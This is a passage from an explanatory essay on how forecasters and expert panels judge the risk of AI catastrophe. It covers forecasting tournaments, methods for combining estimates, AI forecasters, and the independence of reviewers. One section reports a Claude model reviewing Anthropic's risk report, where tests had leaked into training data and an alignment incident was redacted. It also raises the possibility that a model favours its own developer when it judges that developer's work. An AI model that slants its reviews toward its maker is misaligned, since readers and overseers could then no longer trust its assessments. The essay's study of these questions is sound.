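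The agreement over a thousand years deserves less weight, because nobody has a record of forecasting that far ahead and two groups can reach similar totals by imagining different disasters. The strict definition of catastrophe also does not explain the whole dispute. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group said 32% and the sceptics said 1%.

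The groups also started from different base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group noted that when humans arrived on a continent, many of its large mammals died out. Both patterns are real, and the data can't show which is the better guide to AI. At least one participant responded to evidence about a base rate, lowering their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of early humans and their relatives was less bleak than expected.

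A related difference is how far the two groups trust long theoretical arguments. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged, while the sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if evaluators found the dangerous abilities. However, the concerned group would choose the experts who judged whether a solution had been found, so the sceptics may be unmoved because they distrust those experts, not because they distrust theory.

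Commenters on the summary disagreed about what this difference meant. One suspected the concerned group of special pleading unless it also trusted such arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the opposite prediction. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants about other subjects, so their study can't settle the disagreement.

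### Did motive keep them apart?

Karger and colleagues think the 2022 results are consistent with people seeking confirming evidence when they no longer risk being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, when they could be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

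This is suggestive, but someone who sincerely expected AI to become dangerous once it surpasses people would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later, and confirmation bias can occur without a motive.

Another commenter on the 2023 summary argued that the concerned participants had more at stake, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. But the organisers had picked the sceptics for their low forecasts and the quality of their supporting arguments, which gave the sceptics some reason to defend both. Neither project measured what participants wanted to be true. The lack of movement in their forecasts can't show this either, because people with different priors who exchange arguments but learn few new facts have little reason to converge.

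### Weaknesses of the 2023 project

With only 11 people on each side, a few different recruits could have changed the results. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 11 people at random from each original group, allowing repeats. The concerned group's top few cruxes kept their ranks, but the order of most of the sceptics' cruxes was largely due to chance.

The project also could not separate the effects of expertise from those of concern about AI. All the concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. If the groups treated theory or base rates differently, the cause could be their opinion of AI, their training or the traits that draw people to forecasting tournaments. A better design would have four groups, adding worried superforecasters and a larger number of sceptical AI researchers.

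The study had no comparison group that made forecasts over the same eight weeks without meeting an opponent. The weeks after GPT-4's release were eventful, so some of the concerned participants would probably have lowered their estimates even without those meetings.

Open Philanthropy's role in the project is also a concern. It funded the project and recommended participants, its staff suggested some of the sceptics' reading, and its researchers were to judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The reading was also mainly one-sided, since the concerned group had no matching course of sceptical essays. If these choices had an effect, they should have raised the sceptics' estimates of the risk, so it is more striking that the sceptics held to their views.

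The most serious doubt is whether people can predict their own reactions, so values calculated from their answers are rough. Participants considered one crux twice, first for about ten minutes and later for about an hour. It described two AI disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. In the shorter session, the concerned group's median estimate of existential risk after such disasters was 37%. In the longer one it was 17%, which was lower than their initial estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered them because politicians had begun to pay attention.

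### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table, based on the institute's companion article *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

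| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Each of the four results favours the experts by between two and four to one. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to one. But they are closely related, because a single surprise about how fast language models improve could have produced all four, so the fair combined ratio is much closer to that of a single result.

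Experts working in their own fields were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change. On climate technology, the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts predicted faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better record on AI may partly reflect a habit of expecting their own field to move quickly.

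The institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Readers therefore can't use the scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. The scoring covered only 38 questions over three years, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

An error in a near-term forecast should change a long-run estimate only if that estimate depended on the forecast. The 2023 sceptics already gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. Raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would increase their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%. But many of them also argued that there was too little time before 2100 for anything to go so badly wrong. If powerful AI arrives decades earlier than they expected, that argument weakens, and they should raise their estimates by more. A superforecaster who doubts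 that an AI would ever want to kill everyone has much less reason to make a larger increase.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by nine to one on the speed of AI progress, but it would again leave open how dangerous such an AI would be.

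### A joint statement in 2025

Two other camps looked for common ground without a tournament. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon surpasses people. That month the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread through society over decades, much as electricity did. In November, authors from both sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*.

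The sceptics and the worried experts agreed that AI that could do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future, and that AI would remain a normal technology until then. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that governments should be able to see what AI companies are doing. They still disagreed about how soon such AI would come and how quickly it would change the world.

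The statement lists shared opinions, so it can't show that either side's judgment improved. But the authors had publicly committed to opposing views only seven months earlier. Now that they have agreed on what they would think if such AI arrived, it will be harder for either side to reinterpret its arrival later. Like the 2023 participants, they could agree on present policies while disagreeing about when such AI will arrive. To turn the statement into a test, they would have to say which abilities, by which year, would count against each side's view.

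## Combining the judgments of people who disagree

Officials setting AI policy now can't wait for the two sides to agree, so they may want a single figure that takes account of both. On questions with known answers, combined forecasts usually beat those of a typical individual. But when people disagree as widely as they do about AI, the result depends heavily on how someone combines their estimates. An organiser could get a combined risk of anything from 0.12% to 20% from the 2023 project's estimates by choosing which formula to use and whose estimates to include.

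### What averaging can and can't cancel

Suppose 25 cheap thermometers hang in the same room. Each has its own random error, typically about 3 degrees, and the factory set them all 2 degrees too high. Averaging the readings removes most of the random error but leaves the factory's mistake. If b is the shared error, s is the typical size of the individual errors and n is the number of readings, then:

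expected squared error of the average = b² + s²/n

The expected squared error for one thermometer is 4 + 9 = 13, which gives a typical error of 3.6 degrees. For the average of all 25, it is 4 + 9/25 = 4.36, which gives a typical error of 2.1 degrees. The average of a million thermometers would still be off by about 2 degrees, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share.

If one forecaster misreads a question and another forgets a relevant fact, their mistakes may cancel when their forecasts are combined. But if all the forecasters have read the same essays or want the same answer, combining their forecasts won't remove the error they share, however many of them take part.

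Inviting people from the other side helps if the two sides err in opposite directions. Suppose two people put a risk at 1% and 9%. If the correct figure is 5%, their average is exactly right. If it is 15%, both estimates are too low, by 14 and 6 points, and their average is 10 points too low, which is no better than the average of their two errors.

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) call a crowd wise if its expected error is smaller than an individual's, so a wise crowd can still be badly wrong if the individual would do worse. They show that a simple average can lose to an individual chosen for skill, but that there is always some rule for combining judgments, fixed in advance, that makes the crowd wise. Finding that rule requires some knowledge of the members' skill and bias, which nobody can measure for judgments about AI catastrophe.

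### What improved forecasts in tests

The largest tests come from the Good Judgment Project, which won a series of forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without 45 minutes of training. The training taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. After the first year, the project grouped the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

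The table gives second-year Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always answered 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Improvement on untrained individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.39 | |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 | 8% |
| In a team, untrained | 0.32 | 18% |
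| In a team, trained | 0.28 | 28% |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.19 | 51% |

The training effect is small but has held up. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% across four years of tournaments. Teamwork helped more. People who talk to each other lose some independence, but team members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning, which evidently made up for that loss.

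The superforecasters' result is harder to apply to AI risk. They were the best forecasters to begin with, so teamwork doesn't fully explain their accuracy. They also made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Frequent revision helps when a question closes within months and the news keeps changing, but it helps much less with a question about 2100.

Good methods can also do worse on a rare event. Forecasters were asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained individuals, who scored 1.31. One surprise doesn't prove that the low forecasts were unreasonable,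 but an assessment of catastrophic risk has to forecast rare events.

### How the project combined its forecasts

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the formula that worked best for combining forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had good records or put in a lot of effort, and it averaged their odds instead of their probabilities. It then usually made the result more extreme. The combined forecasts were up to 60% more accurate than the simple average of a control group, although some of that gain may have come from better forecasters rather than the formula.

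Making an average more extreme sounds reckless, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds a different clue that doubles the odds of an event. Each says 67%, and so does their average. Someone who knew all five clues would multiply the odds by 32 and say 97%. Baron et al. (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula, where p is the average and a is a number above 1:

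adjusted probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

In the example, *a* would have to be 5. If all five had found the same clue, 67% would already be correct and *a* should be 1. The Good Judgment Project could estimate the right value of *a* from hundreds of questions with known answers. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophe, and people who have followed the same debate for years probably share most of their clues.

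### Correcting the analysts' probabilities

Statistical methods also improved the judgments of the 50 British analysts in the ACH trial, whose probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100%. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set that added up correctly. If an analyst had said 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they would subtract 5 points from each. This cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and averaging all 50 corrected sets cut it to 9. Karvetski and colleagues also found large gains from correction and averaging in their later experiment.

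These gains are less impressive than they look. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, which is lower than the typical analyst's error even after correction. Averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, and Mandel and colleagues found that it reduced the error of randomly generated answers by about as much. But averaging more analysts also brought the tribes closer to the right order, which didn't happen with random answers, so the analysts did know something. Most of the reduction in error came from the first few people, so a small group may be enough.

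The researchers also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent. This did slightly worse than equal weighting, and Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that such weighting sometimes reduces accuracy. Correcting incoherent answers helps little with the main question about AI, because a person who gives catastrophe 20% and no catastrophe 80% already has probabilities that add up to 100%.

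### One disagreement, many averages

At the end of the 2023 project, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The ordinary average of the two is:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.06%

The other common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product when there are two. The odds are 0.25 and 0.0012:

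√(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%

The first answer is six times the second, although both give the two sides equal weight.

The ordinary average makes sense for someone who thinks that one side has the right picture of the world but can't tell which. The risk is then equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, which averages to 10%. The geometric mean treats both estimates as imperfect readings of the same evidence. It also gives the same result whether the two sides update on new evidence before or after combining their estimates. If both learn something that quadruples the odds, the geometric mean gives 6.5% either way, while the ordinary average gives 25% if they update first and 31% if they combine first.

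Each rule also has a weakness that a committed participant could exploit. The ordinary average barely changes when a low estimate gets even lower, so one person with a high estimate can keep a small panel's average up. The geometric mean is so sensitive to extremely low estimates that one person can pull it down almost as far as they like. If the sceptic's figure were Thorstad's 0.00002%, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.02%.

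The choice of members is just as important. The table is based on a hypothetical panel of 22 members in which every concerned member says 20% and every sceptic says 0.12%.

| Concerned members | Sceptics | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 14% | 4.4% | 20% |
| 11 | 11 | 10% | 1.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 15 | 6.4% | 0.65% | 0.12% |

Replacing four people on the balanced panel is enough to move the median from 10% to either extreme. The median usually protects a group from a few wild answers, but it is a poor choice when the group has split into two camps, because it falls in whichever camp has the majority. Making the result more extreme would add another choice. Setting *a* to 2 in Baron's formula lowers the balanced panel's average from 10% to 1.2% and its geometric mean from 1.7% to 0.03%.

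An organiser's choice of members and of the rule for combining their estimates can determine the result, even if the organiser doesn't intend it to. The organiser should therefore publish the rule and the method of selecting members before anyone gives an estimate, and publish every individual estimate afterwards so that readers can recalculate the result under another rule.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

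Some critics would reject all these averages. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that a forecaster can justify a probability with the frequency of similar past events, a well-tested theory or personal judgment. Human extinction from AI has no comparable past events and no such theory, so forecasters have only their judgment to rely on. A good record on elections doesn't show that someone's judgment is good on this subject, and averaging many untested judgments doesn't show that they are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

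Estimates of other catastrophic risks show that a shared model can still leave plenty of room for prior commitments. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates of the probability of various global disasters. In one case, researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The low estimate came from Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done such research, and the high one came from a team that included Marc Lipsitch, one of its leading critics.

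In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes that officials keep asking for probabilities. He would have them also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank.

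- **Belief** in a star is 1/6, because one side definitely has one.
- **Plausibility** is 4/6, because only two sides definitely don't.
- **Probability** might be 1/3, the share of stars on the sides seen so far.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability does not show. An expert who says 25% may mean that the evidence is complete and a quarter of it points to catastrophe, or that 0.1% of the possible evidence points to catastrophe, 0.3% points against it and the rest is missing. Lohn shows that the two camps in the 2023 project could, mathematically, have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. It is unknown whether they do, because nobody asked them.

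This distinction is useful, but assessors still have to choose a formula. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If they consider the rest to be evidence against a catastrophe, it is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and accepts that his measures, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

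Defenders of probabilities reply that every decision implies a probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. For an official who cares only about expected costs, the safeguard is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.2%. If that official turns it down because nobody knows the probability, they are acting as if it were below 0.2%.

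The reply is correct, but the decision implies only that the probability is above or below 0.2%. The balanced panel's figures of 1.7% and 10% are both above that threshold, so the official can buy the safeguard without choosing between them. If the safeguard cost $50 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and the decision would depend on the averaging rule. An assessment that gave a range and the threshold for each decision would show officials when the disagreement mattered. This would also address much of Narayanan and Kapoor's concern, since a policy justified at both ends of the range doesn't depend on a precise estimate.

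### Expert panels

Expert panels combine judgments through discussion and drafting rather than with a formula, but someone still has to choose the members and decide what to do when they disagree.

About 30 governments, along with bodies such as the EU and the UN, nominate an advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. AI companies and civil society groups may comment on drafts, but the chair and a team of independent writers control the text. Letting companies contribute what they know without deciding the wording addresses the most obvious financial conflict of interest. It does not address the influence of the writers' own published views and research programmes.

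The report describes disagreement in words rather than numbers. Its January 2025 edition said that some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of AI in the next several years, some considered it likely, and others saw it as a risk of modest likelihood that deserved attention because it would be so severe. Reporting the separate views is better than stating a compromise that nobody believes. But "some" could mean three people or sixty, so readers can't tell how widely each view is held.

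The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. These rules prevent one country or company from dominating the panel, but 30 of the 40 members could still hold the same view of catastrophic risk, which could matter more, judging by the table above. The panel also has to agree on a summary for governments, which could easily leave out minority opinions.

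The question of prior commitment arises most directly with Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. He signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops what it considers safer kinds of AI. His reputation and his organisation depend partly on the danger being real. But few people without strong views know the subject as well. He became publicly alarmed only after decades of building the technology, and he lost some standing among colleagues who disagreed.

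The report Bengio chaired is restrained in some ways. It recommends no policies and includes the opinion that loss of control is implausible, which he plainly doesn't share. But a chair can also influence a report by choosing its writers and topics, and readers have no other version to compare it with. Appointing a co-chair known for the opposite view would be a better safeguard than asking Bengio to stay quiet, which would only hide his opinion.

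A panel can also understate a danger. Brysse and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists, including those who write the UN climate panel's assessments, had tended to do so. They blamed professional norms of caution and restraint, which make scientists more afraid of raising a false alarm than of missing a real danger. In 2007, for example, the climate panel projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because it couldn't estimate the effect well. The panel disclosed this omission in the text, but many readers remembered only the range.

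One of Brysse's co-authors, the historian Naomi Oreskes, is a prominent critic of people who deny climate change, so this finding also has an author with a prior commitment. An AI panel may not behave like a climate panel, because climate scientists had far more data and agreed more about the basic mechanism. A cautious drafting process can't be assumed to cancel out a worried chair's bias, because the two biases would have to be the same size and nobody has measured either.

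Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. A panel assessing AI risk could do this before drafting its report and publish how many members held each view. Members could then disagree with the chair anonymously.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have no savings or careers to protect, and they have quickly become good forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In mid-2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. By spring 2026, the season analysed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), their lead had fallen to 1.25 points. In the summer it was 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from a tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval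 Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Other comparisons agree. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents have become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on a separate benchmark, ForecastBench. A year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. (He now works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so his change of mind also suits his employer.)

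The summer results also show that a larger pool is not always more accurate. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best bots did. Weak forecasters probably lowered the large team's score. Shared errors may also have contributed, since many bots are likely to run on the same few models, and copies of one model add little independent judgment.

These contests use questions that are answered soon, so a bot's record, like a superforecaster's, is little evidence of how well it can forecast extinction. AI systems are also not free of other people's commitments, since they learned about AI risk from the writings of the people who disagree about it, and the companies that train them can influence how they talk about the subject.

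### AI systems as reviewers

AI has a poorer record at judging research on AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which one in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Assuming one answer per pair, a model that guessed would reach 60% about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models would reach it more often. When Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

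The test measures agreement with experts, who may have commitments of their own. A model with better judgment than theirs could therefore also score badly, but nothing in the results suggests this happened. A model that forecasts elections well may still be unable to tell a good safety argument from a bad one.

Anthropic nevertheless asked a Claude model, Mythos 5, to review part of its August 2026 risk report before publication. The Next Web reports that the model had access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and took 24 minutes to look for anything the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted without good reason. Claude began by acknowledging that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

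- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it released the report without doing so.

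At least the second criticism was about something serious. thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission elsewhere in the report that a filter meant to keep one set of transcripts out of training had been misconfigured for several generations of models, and notes that Claude's review cited that section. Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. An agreed text usually leaves out such dissent, and the report gave outside readers no other way to learn of it.

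Claude could read more in minutes than a human reviewer could in weeks, and it produced criticisms that Anthropic had reason to dislike. But Anthropic trained Claude, wrote its instructions and decided what to publish. A company also risks little by publishing a few moderate criticisms, because they make the rest of the report more believable. Readers can't tell from the published review whether Claude missed something worse.

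Anthropic could test whether Claude catches faults in a risk assessment, and whether it favours Anthropic, with two cheap experiments that would be hard to run on people. It could plant known faults in a draft, such as a missing survey answer counted as a no, and see how many Claude caught. It could also give fresh copies of the model the same evidence under a rival developer's name. If Claude judged the rival more harshly, readers would know roughly how much it favoured Anthropic.

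## What makes a reviewer independent

Claude owned no shares in Anthropic when it reviewed the company's risk report, but Anthropic had trained it, instructed it and decided what to publish. Human reviewers can also be independent in some respects but not others. Independence has at least six parts. Each hypothetical reviewer below lacks one of them but would look independent to someone who checked only the other five.

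| Part of independence | A hard case |
|---|---|
| Who pays | A university team charges nothing for its review, but its other research relies on free computing time from the developer |
| Who chooses the reviewer | A public fund pays, but the developer picks from the fund's list and always picks the same mild critic |
| Who controls access | A regulator appoints and pays the reviewer, who sees only the test records the developer selects |
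| Who can block publication | The reviewer may reach any conclusion, but the developer may delete confidential passages and decides what is confidential |
| Social ties | The reviewer takes no money, but belongs to the same small research community as the authors and has friends among them |
| Outlook | The reviewer has never met the authors, but learned about AI risk from the same essays and trusts the same arguments |

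Campaign groups face the same questions when they send a report to reviewers who share their donors or their views. Research on pollution control, courts, accounting and medicine gives some idea of which parts of a reviewer's independence matter most.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions from auditors they chose and paid themselves. The state had rules to keep auditors honest, such as a three-year limit on auditing the same plant and loss of certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

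Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with the state regulator. They took 473 plants and changed the system for a randomly chosen half:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings.
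- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the rechecks found levels above it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
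| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that rechecks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

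Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the average cut is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the average cut to 0.11 standard deviations.

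The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks.

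An AI developer that chooses and pays its own reviewers is in the same position as the Gujarat plants that chose and paid their own auditors. It could copy much of the remedy, since a second team can rerun a safety test and compare the scores. Engineers in Gujarat could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, typically within ten days, but nobody can check the probability of an AI catastrophe that way. Paying reviewers for accuracy could therefore make the test results in a risk report more accurate without improving its overall rating.

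### Knowing who hired you

Rechecks can deter auditors from making up numbers, as many of the Gujarat auditors apparently did, but they may do less about reviewers who sincerely come to share their client's view. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process moral seduction and argue that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

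An experiment on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists supports the idea. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 of these experts to review the files of real sex offenders. A lawyer spent about 15 minutes with them and told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. Both groups then rated the same cases on a standard psychopathy checklist scored out of 40.

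Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary disagreement would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The difference was smaller on a second instrument that relies less on the expert's judgment. A rating such as "very low" depends heavily on judgment, so it may be especially open to this kind of influence.

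The researchers later sent the experts their scores. Public employees tended to think private practitioners would be the biased ones, and older experts suspected younger ones. A reviewer's assurance that they are independent is therefore weak evidence that they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed the bias. The experiment had no group working for a neutral party, so it can't show whether one side's scores shifted or both did.

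Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert note that one team produced it with letters from the hiring party, while another team used the same letters and found no effect. Murrie's experts had met a lawyer and believed the case was real, which may explain why the effect was clearer in that study.

Company auditors have a similar conflict, because the organisations they audit can hire, pay and fire them. According to *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* in MIT Sloan Management Review, the American profession replies that auditors can still be independent enough for people to rely on their work. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this by asking 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms to each judge five doubtful pieces of accounting. Auditors who imagined that the company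 had hired them approved 29%, while those who imagined working for an outside investor approved 21%.

That gap is modest, and the cases had no clearly correct answer, so nobody can say which group judged better. But these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

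The same researchers then tried to separate the effect of pay from the effect of taking a side. They asked members of the public to advise either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, which a panel of professors had valued at $14 million. Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the chance of future work. Afterwards, each adviser gave a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to the professors' figure. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. When asked how far their role had swayed them, the two groups admitted to a combined shift of about $1 million.

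The type of pay made no significant difference, but with only 56 advisers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even advisers on a fixed fee leaned towards their client. This is compatible with the Gujarat trial, which changed who chose the auditor as well as who paid. Together, the studies suggest that a flat fee is not enough to make a reviewer independent if the reviewer still thinks of the developer as a client.

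### Who can keep a report from being published

Honest reviewers can still mislead the public if someone else decides which of their reports to publish. Medicine has the best evidence on this. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

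The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual checks for bias, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A reviewer who checked each study for technical faults would therefore have missed the problem. One warning sign was that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often.

Companies might test better drugs or choose weaker rivals for comparison. To account for this, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

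Most of this difference arose because trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The difference shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after medical journals began to require preregistration in 2005, although other rules and attitudes changed at about the same time.

A developer could produce the same effect even if every reviewer is honest. The impartial assessor in the earlier example wrote "low risk" in 90% of low-risk cases and 10% of high-risk ones, which raised a reader's confidence that the risk was low from 50% to 90%. Suppose the developer secretly commissions three separate reviews from such assessors and publishes a single favourable one if there is any. At least one will be favourable in 99.9% of low-risk cases and 27% of high-risk ones, so a reader who sees a favourable review should be only 79% confident that the risk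 is low. A public register that listed each review before work on it began would reveal the two unpublished ones.

Control over access can have the same effect earlier, because a developer that withholds the worst records has less need to block the report. Access matters because reviewers can't find faults in records they haven't seen, but none of these studies tested it separately, and there are no measurements of how much is enough. A reviewer can at least list what they asked for and didn't receive.

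### Friends and people who think alike

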